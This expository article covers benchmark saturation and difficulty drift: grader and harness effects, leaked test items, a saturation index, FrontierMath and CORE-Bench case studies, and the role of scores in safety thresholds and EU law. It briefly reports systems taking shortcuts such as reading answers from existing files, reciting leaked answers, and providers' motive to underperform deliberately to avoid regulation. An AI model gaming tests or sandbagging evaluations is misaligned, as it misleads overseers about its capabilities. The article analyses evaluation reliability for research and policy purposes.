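# Benchmark saturation and difficulty drift in measuring AI capabilities

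## How a benchmark turns tasks into a capability claim

Researchers use an AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring elevations. They could rely on the mark because it did not move. But the people who maintain AI benchmarks correct faulty questions, swap in harder ones, rewrite the scoring programs and allow systems more time and more tools, all while the systems themselves are changing.

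Saturation and difficulty drift make it hard to say how fast AI is improving. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems all score near its ceiling. The test then no longer separates those systems, and someone has to replace or revise it. "Difficulty drift" is a descriptive term here, not an established technical one. It means a change in how hard a test is that a reader could mistake for a change in the systems. The test keeps its name, but its items, its graders or the conditions under which systems run have changed. Drift can make a test easier or harder, and some of it is deliberate and sensible, such as correcting a wrong answer key.

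### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. Each problem is an item, and the grader, meaning whatever determines if an answer counts as correct, is a rule that the final answer must match the answer key exactly. The aggregate score is the share of problems a system gets right. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K to illustrate how a task (the word problems) stands in for a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a metric scores the task, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items, and 17.1% used another language model for some of the judging.

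A benchmark result can depend heavily on the grader. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates. The success test was so brittle that a superficial change in how the model formatted its code could make the code fail.

An evaluator runs a model on a benchmark item through a harness, which consists of the software, tools, prompts and budget used to run the system. A language model itself is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a number for each possible next token. To get it to answer a word problem, an evaluator has to add a program that cuts text into tokens, a procedure for choosing among the possible next tokens, and a prompt that turns the problem into an input. Commercial systems often also come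 with hidden instructions, filters and external programs. Harding and Sharadin regard the line between the model and these surroundings as largely conventional, and they suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model may as well count as part of it. The line matters in practice because the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently systems learn to act in unfamiliar abstract environments, in a specialised "Provider Adapter" harness, and 62.7% in the benchmark's neutral standard harness.

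A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people reaches on the same items. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included one.

The last step is to go from the score to a claim about what the system can do. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles included any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Small details in the questions can undermine it. For example, a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, contains numbers that the examiners chose for easy arithmetic. Bean and colleagues point out that success on this benchmark would not predict success with larger numbers.

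### Score, ability and capability

Capability, in what follows, means success on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. "Solves unseen grade-school word problems nine times in ten, in one attempt, without a calculator" describes a capability. A score is a narrower thing, a fact about particular items that a particular grader marked after a run in a particular harness. Ability is different again. It is the number that a statistical model assigns to a system in order to explain its scores, and its units come from the statistical model, so an ability of 1.3 has no meaning until someone connects it to tasks. (Harding and Sharadin, like most philosophers, use "ability" and "capability" interchangeably.)

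Success on a task may not be enough to establish a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, with a perfect record of telling Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin had already seen those vases and memorised their labels, his record would be evidence that he recognises them but not that he can detect forgeries. They cite similar cases in language models. One group of researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects. Another found that BERT did well on tests of logical entailment by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Harding and Sharadin propose varying the input to check for such problems. If a system is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when an evaluator changes 23 to 24, and should stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. They concede that this check has limits,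 since in translation, for instance, any change to the text may change the task.

Agreement between tests is another kind of evidence, if it is selective. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. Otherwise, the scores may agree because of a general skill at benchmarks.

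The words "under stated conditions" are disputed. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if, under *some* set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is directed at the task. On this account, a better prompt reveals a capability the model already had. This suits an evaluator who wants to know the worst a system could do. It works less well for comparisons over time, because a low score in an earlier year could never show that the system of that year lacked the capability; perhaps nobody had found the right prompt. Comparisons between years therefore need to specify the conditions.

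### A score that rises from 40% to 55%

A hypothetical benchmark has 200 mathematics questions. Last year's best system answered 80 correctly and this year's best answered 110, so the published score rose from 40% to 55%. Five different histories could explain this increase. In all but the first, this year's system is no better at mathematics than last year's.

| What changed | How 80 correct answers become 110 | Last year's system, rerun on this year's test |
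|---|---|---|
| The system improved | It solves 30 questions that its predecessor could not | 40% |
| The items got easier | Maintainers drop 60 questions that the system always failed and add 60 of which it solves half | 55% |
| Items leaked | The new system trained on 50 typical questions and recites the answers; it still solves 40% of the other 150, which makes 60 | 40% |
| The grader became more lenient | The old grader rejected 30 answers that the new one accepts | 55% |
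| The budget grew | The system always solves 20 questions, solves 120 half the time and never solves 60; a second attempt at each failed question lifts the expected total from 20 + 60 to 20 + 90 | 55% |

The grader's row covers two opposite situations that produce the same totals. If the 30 answers were right and the old grader rejected them because the system wrote 0.5 where the key had 1/2, last year's 40% was too low. If the answers were wrong and the new grader is too lax, this year's 55% is too high.

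Rerunning last year's system catches three of the four false signs of improvement, but it misses leaked questions. The older system never saw those questions, so it scores 40% again and the improvement looks confirmed. Only new questions of the same difficulty would reveal the leak, and their difficulty would have to be checked separately.

Luck is unlikely to explain the 15-point rise. If one treats the two results as independent samples of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the rise is three times the standard error. With 50 questions, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the same rise would be weak evidence of a real difference. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

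Published results usually lack the detail needed to tell these histories apart. In *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans many academic subjects. Accuracy on MMLU has kept rising, but without results for each question, it is unclear whether the cause is a real gain, saturation or leaked data. They want evaluators to publish results for each question. Psychometricians, who design and study tests for people, already routinely monitor reused questions for shifts in their statistics, partly because a sudden shift can be the first sign of a leak.

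### Four claims that people rest on scores

The claims that people draw from such numbers differ a good deal in how much they assume.

The claim that system A beats system B ranks the two systems, whatever the size of the gap between them. It requires that both systems faced the same items, grader and harness, or at least that any differences were too small to reverse the result.

Claiming that A beats B by more than B beats C also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which depends on the type of scale. On the invented test, a system that goes from 40% to 55% gains as many points as one that goes from 55% to 70%, but the scoring rule doesn't establish that the two improved equally at mathematics. Comparisons across tests are harder still. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer collection of difficult academic questions, is plainly harder than MMLU, but Lee (2026), in *Why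 it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, sees no obvious way to say by how much.

Claiming that progress is speeding up means claiming that systems gained more in one period than in an earlier period of equal length. This compares two gaps, so all the assumptions about gaps still apply. The test must also stay constant throughout, or someone must join several tests into one scale. A little drift is enough to mislead. If systems really gain 10 points every year, and a new grader adds 5 in the final year, the record will show a steady trend and then an acceleration. In April 2026, Lee examined the best-known chart of AI progress and concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

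The claim that A has reached human level does not follow from any of these, because a system can lead all its rivals and still do worse than most people. The claim needs a human baseline, with details of who took the test, how much time they had and which tools they could use, and it applies only to the kinds of tasks tested. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may come to see it as the model with which artificial general intelligence arrived. Live Science reported that the test's organisers disagreed that a near-perfect score proves this, because closed and deterministic puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

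### Thresholds in safety policies and in law

Several large AI developers now base safety decisions on such claims. Their policies require stronger safeguards before they release a model that reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into computer systems. A developer may act too early if the test used for that threshold has become easier, or too late if the harness is too limited to show what the model can do.

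The European Union has written benchmarks into law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk", which gives its provider extra duties, if it has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The law also presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it directs the European Commission to supplement the benchmarks as technology changes. The Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, whose remit includes classification and evaluation methods, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict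 their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and some of them concerned independent external evaluations of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

How would a benchmark score decide a model's class? Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, offer one worked answer. The Commission's research service published it as an external study, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They take four existing benchmarks and use principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum along which a set of models differs most, to combine them. With each benchmark score as a fraction between 0 and 1, the result is

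$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,(\text{MMLU-Pro}) + 3.27\,(\text{GPQA-diamond}) + 2.30\,(\text{MATH-level-5}) + 1.98\,(\text{HumanEval}) - 5.25$$

The threshold is the score of a reference model. In their illustration, this is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. In the terms used above, this combined score is an ability. If a model rises from 40% to 55% on GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and stays level on the other three benchmarks, its combined score goes up by 3.27 × 0.15, or about 0.49. A model that started at 0.60 would then cross the threshold, even if the 15 points came from leaked questions.

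To guard against this, the proposal specifies the prompting, the sampling settings and the number of runs for each question-and-answer test, and it would forbid providers to train on the test questions. Conversely, a provider who wants to avoid the extra duties has a motive to score low, so the regulator's figure would override the provider's if the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the provider claims to have used.

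Some drift, however, is deliberate. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the authorities revise the benchmarks, thresholds and running instructions every six months, and drop any saturated benchmark. If a threshold rises, a model could leave the high-impact class without having changed. This is a reasonable way to keep track of the most advanced models, but comparing the number of models in the class in two different years would be a poor measure of how far AI had advanced between them.

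## Benchmark saturation and how to measure it

To follow Hobbhahn and colleagues' advice to drop saturated benchmarks, people need a way to tell when a benchmark is saturated. For years researchers had no agreed test for this. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues mapped the creation and saturation of AI benchmarks in *Nature Communications* in 2022. They found that saturation was common, with scores on popular benchmarks often climbing soon after release and then levelling off. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point out that the 2022 study neither defined saturation quantitatively nor analysed its causes. They attempt both, using 60 language model benchmarks.

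### Saturation, stagnation, human level and mastery

By their definition, a benchmark is saturated if the best systems' scores are too close to distinguish and are near the test's practical ceiling. If those scores are close together but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The difference matters because stagnation can end. The benchmark still contains items that no system solves, and a new kind of system, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, may score well above the rest.

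Systems can surpass human performance on a benchmark without saturating it. Suppose that graduate students average 70% on a large test and the five best systems score between 75% and 92%. All five beat the students, but their scores are still far enough apart to rank them clearly. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because good baselines are often missing.

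Mastery means being able to do a task, not just score well on a test of it. If a benchmark is valid, systems that score near its ceiling can do what its makers set out to measure. But systems that had memorised leaked questions could get the same scores. Faulty items can also hide mastery, as when some SWE-bench programming tests reject working solutions.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea of crowding into a number. They take the scores of the five best systems, written as fractions from $s_1$ (the best) to $s_5$, on a test of $n$ questions. The standard error of a score $s$, meaning the size of the error to expect from having only so many questions, is

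$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha = 0.5$$

With an exponent $\alpha$ of 1 this would be the textbook formula for a proportion. The exponent of 0.5 shrinks the test to the square root of its real size. The standard error of the gap between first and fifth place, the gap expressed in those standard errors (the normalised range), and the saturation index are then

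$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise, and it drops towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. They also have a simpler yes-or-no rule, under which the top systems count as statistically alike if the gap is at most 1.96 standard errors.

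Take a test of 1,000 questions on which the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. With the exponent at 0.5, the 1,000 questions count as about 31.6. The standard error of the gap is √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 31.6), or about 6 percentage points. The 2-point gap is about a third of that, and the index comes out at 0.89. Other exponents give very different answers for the same scores:

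| Exponent α | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | Normalised range R | Index S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.6 points | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 0.5 (the default) | 31.6 | 6.0 points | 0.34 | 0.89 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.88 | 0.03 | Low |

Even in the last row, the gap is below 1.96 standard errors, so the systems still count as alike under the yes-or-no rule, but the index puts the benchmark in the low bin. The index falls so steeply that it is already about 0.02 when the gap reaches the rule's threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

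Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5 because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and at full size the largest would have very small standard errors and low index values. This reason concerns how index values spread across the collection, and it doesn't show that a 1,000-question test is as noisy as one with 32 questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and its five best systems were 11.4 points apart in their data. They describe it as a test that still separates systems well, but with their exponent the gap is only 1.23 standard errors, so their own yes-or-no rule would count those systems as alike. With the textbook formula, the gap is nearly nine standard errors. That formula is a better starting point for judging whether two systems differ on a particular test, though the judgment also has to allow for noise the formula leaves out,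 such as variation between runs.

Their sensitivity check supports this. They recomputed the index with other settings and compared the results by rank correlation (1 means the benchmarks stay in the same order) and by the share of benchmarks that stayed in the same bin.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Three top systems instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Exponent 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
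| Exponent 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, but only 11 of the 60 keep their label when the exponent goes from 0.5 to 1. Akhtar and colleagues reply that most of those that change label move to a neighbouring bin. That offers some reassurance for comparing how crowded two benchmarks are at the top, but much less for counting how many are saturated.

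Another limitation of the index is that it in effect measures only how close the top scores are to each other, not how close they are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires top scores near the ceiling, but the ceiling is usually unknown, so they use the best observed score instead, which puts the best system at the ceiling by definition. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, the top systems scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other, and the index was higher, at 0.99. They recognise that LiveBench looks like stagnation, but they still label it "very high saturation".

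### What goes with saturation

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found mentions of 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that had public documentation, clear scoring rules, reasonably current leaderboards and at least five mentions in developers' reports. They then added some from highly cited papers and others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark.

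Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. Given the sensitivity check, "nearly half" is best read as the result for one setting of the index. It also applies to one point in time. The example leaderboards include models from 2025, such as GPT-5, and some of the other 31 benchmarks may well have become saturated since.

Larger tests had lower index values, partly because the formula includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks have identical scores, the one with more questions gets the lower index. The practical advice Akhtar and colleagues draw from this result is still sound, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

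The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Citation counts showed no significant association after the researchers controlled for age. They suggest that scores converge over years of exposure as developers keep optimising against a fixed target, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. The trend could also arise because people wrote the older benchmarks to challenge weaker systems.

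Age also accounts for some of the apparent differences in durability between benchmark designs. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Multiple-choice tests did no worse than tests with free-form answers. Expert-written benchmarks did seem to last longer than others of similar age, which is the main encouraging result for designers.

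Many benchmark makers keep their test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on private tests alone, having found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. Of their results, this is the most likely to mislead, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that split about one time in 15. A sample this small could hardly have shown a benefit, so the finding gives very little reason to think that secrecy doesn't help.

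### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 98%

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a very hard benchmark can become saturated, and how much it can change before then. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched this tier of its FrontierMath collection in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. Epoch published two and used the other 48 for scoring. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5%, or two or three problems.

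Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. The test was also changing by then. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem on 13 November 2025 because they were increasingly running out. In January 2026 it repaired two problems, one with a faulty problem statement and one with a faulty grader. Fixing the grader gave credit to five configurations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 that had answered correctly.

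Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. A leak would be expected to produce the opposite difference, and this one is not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. That solution is therefore weaker evidence of mathematical skill than the author had intended.

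Far larger repairs followed. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43, 41 of them private. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a commercial blog post, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected Tier 4 with 88%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. QbitAI reports that the model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

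The repairs can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Even on the generous assumption that the best system of July 2025 had solved three problems and had also given good answers to all 12 that Epoch later corrected, it would have scored at most 15 out of 41, or 37%, on the new version. The effect of the larger token budget is harder to account for. Epoch reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models after the change, so the launch score and the September score come from systems that worked under different limits.

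The repairs also show why a benchmark's true ceiling is hard to know. If correct answers had been marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original 50. Systems could have clustered at that score, and progress would have appeared to stall.

Epoch has a harder test of mastery, *FrontierMath Erdős*, for which Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Mathematicians had left all 68 problems unsolved, and Bloom picked them partly for their difficulty, so a highly skilled system could still score low. The result does show that there was plenty of room to improve beyond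 Tier 4.

### What CORE-Bench measured after its scores filled up

The usual response to saturation is to replace the test with a harder one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this throws away useful information. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which a system has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. After a Claude-based system came close to a perfect score, they examined the top systems' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Weaker systems had rarely got far enough to encounter these problems.

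They corrected the benchmark and added some tasks, for a total of 39. It was still saturated, with the best system solving every task and several others missing only one. Nadgir and colleagues applied Akhtar and colleagues' yes-or-no rule to confirm that the top five systems were statistically alike, but almost any top five would pass that rule on such a small test. With the exponent at 0.5, a fifth-placed system that solved only 25 of the 39 tasks would still have counted as indistinguishable from a perfect one. Their conclusion also holds with the textbook formula, because the actual gap was a single task.

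Next they tested whether the systems could do the same work in other fields. The best systems again scored at or near 100% on 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. This is evidence of mastery because it makes it less likely that developers had merely tuned their systems to the original tasks, although 19 tasks is a small sample.

The accuracy figures did not show other differences. GPT-5.3-Codex and a high-effort setting of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but the former cost about 60% less to run. When the researchers repeated the tasks and asked five systems how confident they were, the average stated confidence was 32%, against an actual success rate of 93%, and none of the five systems' confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Accuracy also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's own Codex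 CLI and 51.3% in a harness called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Accuracy had therefore saturated only for particular combinations of model and harness.

Finally, they tested whether the systems help people. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions of up to three hours each, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI agent. Working alone took an estimated 2.11 times as long. The true ratio may be higher, since five of the 25 solo sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. But the five participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they had help, and there were no independently verified answers to check the results against. The estimate is promising, though the experiment was small, and accuracy scores could not have provided it even on an unsaturated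 benchmark.

### Why a saturated test cannot rule out danger

Saturation is a more serious problem when a benchmark informs safety decisions. Developers often test for a dangerous capability indirectly, using tasks easier than the dangerous activity, which any system capable of that activity should also manage. If a system fails despite a good harness and a real effort to get the best out of it, the developer can conclude that it lacks the capability. If it passes, the developer can't conclude either way, because a system that can barely do the hardest task gets the same perfect score as one that could do far harder things. The score sets only a lower bound on the system's abilities, so it can't rule out the dangerous capability.

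Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. One of its thresholds for stricter safeguards was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic's pre-release *System Card* (2026) for the model acknowledges that it had "roughly reached" the benchmark scores below which the company could simply rule this out. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, based mainly on qualitative impressions of how it handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the job. Their views are relevant evidence because they knew both the model and the job, but they are a small group with a stake in the company, and an outsider can't rerun their judgement like a test. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". It also prepared a sabotage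 risk report on the model to the standard that would apply above the threshold, so that compliance with its policy would depend less on a subjective call.

Computer security had the same problem. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's concession in the Opus 4.6 system card that it could no longer use current cyber benchmarks to track progress. The model solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, given 30 attempts at each. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of a later system card, Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

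Saturation can also stop a test from confirming a danger, because a high score on a test that has become too easy may be weak evidence that a model could cause real harm. Before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. That version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 nevertheless classes the result as inconclusive, because the evaluation appeared saturated and the model's targets were simulated people.

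## Task difficulty and why it changes

Difficulty is a relation between a question and the population answering it, so it can change when the population changes, even if the question stays the same. For example, a question that 90% of graduate students and 30% of ten-year-olds answer correctly has a different difficulty for each group, and neither is its true difficulty.

A test of knowledge about Taiwan became a poorer match for the models taking it within seven weeks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports that its developers chose the questions using a pool of models fixed on 24 August 2026, and aimed for scores between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard were in that range. Another 22 scored above it, with a top score of 91.6%. The other 57 scored below it, so the mismatch reflects a wider mix of models as well as better ones.

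If newer models score higher because they know more about Taiwan, the test is working as intended. Comparisons are misleading when a system's chance of success changes for some other reason.

### Human and machine difficulty

People and AI systems can find different items hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Human and model difficulty were related: the model Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles with no correct judgments and 46.8% of those with three. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct judgments, and the researchers could not find a single cause when they inspected them. Three judgments are a coarse measure, since three people will all fail a puzzle that half of all people can solve one time in eight. Even so, the 72.5% success rate suggests that these were not the hardest puzzles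 for the model. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which models solve complex problems but often fail on seemingly simpler ones.

Two questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models, which matters whenever one test item replaces another. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the public and private subsets of its abstract puzzles were meant to match in how many people could solve them and how hard people found them, so that scores on one subset would predict scores on another. This is a sensible precaution, but only results from AI systems can show whether the subsets are also equally hard for those systems.

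Maintainers also can't simply ask a model how hard a question is. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty estimates correlated only 0.34 with actual human difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and the models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the human results. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate reading and writing test items as easier than they were. If maintainers used the latest model to label questions every year, the meaning of "hard" could change.

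### Items that become easier without changing

Test designers use the term "item parameter drift" for a change in an item's statistical parameters between one use of a test and another. In the statistical model that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies to language models, each item has two parameters, difficulty and discrimination (how steeply the chance of success rises with ability). A school science question about vaccines, for example, might become easier after a pandemic even though pupils know no more science in general. Two pupils of equal ability who take the test in different years would then have different chances of answering that question correctly. The term is narrower than difficulty drift, which also covers swapped items and changes to graders or harnesses.

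*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* estimates the ability of a new model while holding the item parameters fixed. If an item has leaked since its parameters were estimated, a new model that recites the answer will get an inflated ability estimate.

Drift can also make an item harder. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks to carry out by typing commands, and the tasks rely on outside software that keeps changing. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defective tasks in version 2.0, and in 12 of them the fault appeared after release. An agent that fails such a task may have done nothing wrong, so this drift understates the progress of later systems. Repairing the tasks changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958), although some moved by up to three places.

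Leaked answers usually make later systems look better than they are, and the problem grows as the answers spread online. The evidence of leaks is strong for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing real faults in public software, for which the original fixes are also public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that OpenAI found every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of these tasks.

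It is harder to say how many points contamination adds to a score. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it classed as contaminated and recalculated the success rates of the ten leading entries. The rates fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark. *BenchChecker* offers two reasons for the difference. Multi-SWE-bench tasks are harder, which may lead models to rely more on memory, and its leading entries used less advanced models. The results don't show how much each reason contributed. Removing tasks also changes the mix that remains, so the recalculated rates are not exactly what the systems would have scored if nothing had leaked.

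Another way to look for leaks is to predict a task's difficulty from its features and check whether it is easier for models than predicted. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried this on a SWE-bench task that OpenAI had discussed as an example of contamination. The task was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. This is consistent with a leak, but unless the predictions are very accurate, they will be off by as much for many uncontaminated tasks. The method is therefore better suited to choosing tasks for closer inspection than to proving a leak.

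Developers can also train a system for a test without seeing any of the test's items. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises scores on the coached parts but makes the test a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. A coached system has gained some real ability, but less than its score suggests.

### Rebuilding a test from scratch

If familiarity has inflated the scores on a test, they should fall on a new test made in the same way. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). ImageNet is a collection of photographs for image classifiers to label, and researchers had been tuning their systems to it for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid online workers checked the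 labels under the original instructions, and the researchers then selected 10,000 new images. They also made a new 2,000-image version of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. When a model was scored as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses, the best model's drop equaled about five years of progress in the field.

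Recht and colleagues nevertheless concluded that overfitting to the old test was an unlikely cause. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so they should have lost the most. In fact the order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the results closely followed the line

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

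with both accuracies in per cent. Models that scored 60% and 80% on the old test would score about 46% and 69% on the new one, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 22. The more likely explanation was that the new images were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a label fits a picture, with about ten workers per image. The raw Flickr pool contained many poor images. If a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both had a measured frequency of 75%, the Flickr image was more likely to have scored that high by chance. Its true frequency was probably lower, which made the new images harder despite the matching. Engstrom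 and colleagues compare this to flipping a large pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins look two-headed, but they will average five heads over the next ten flips.

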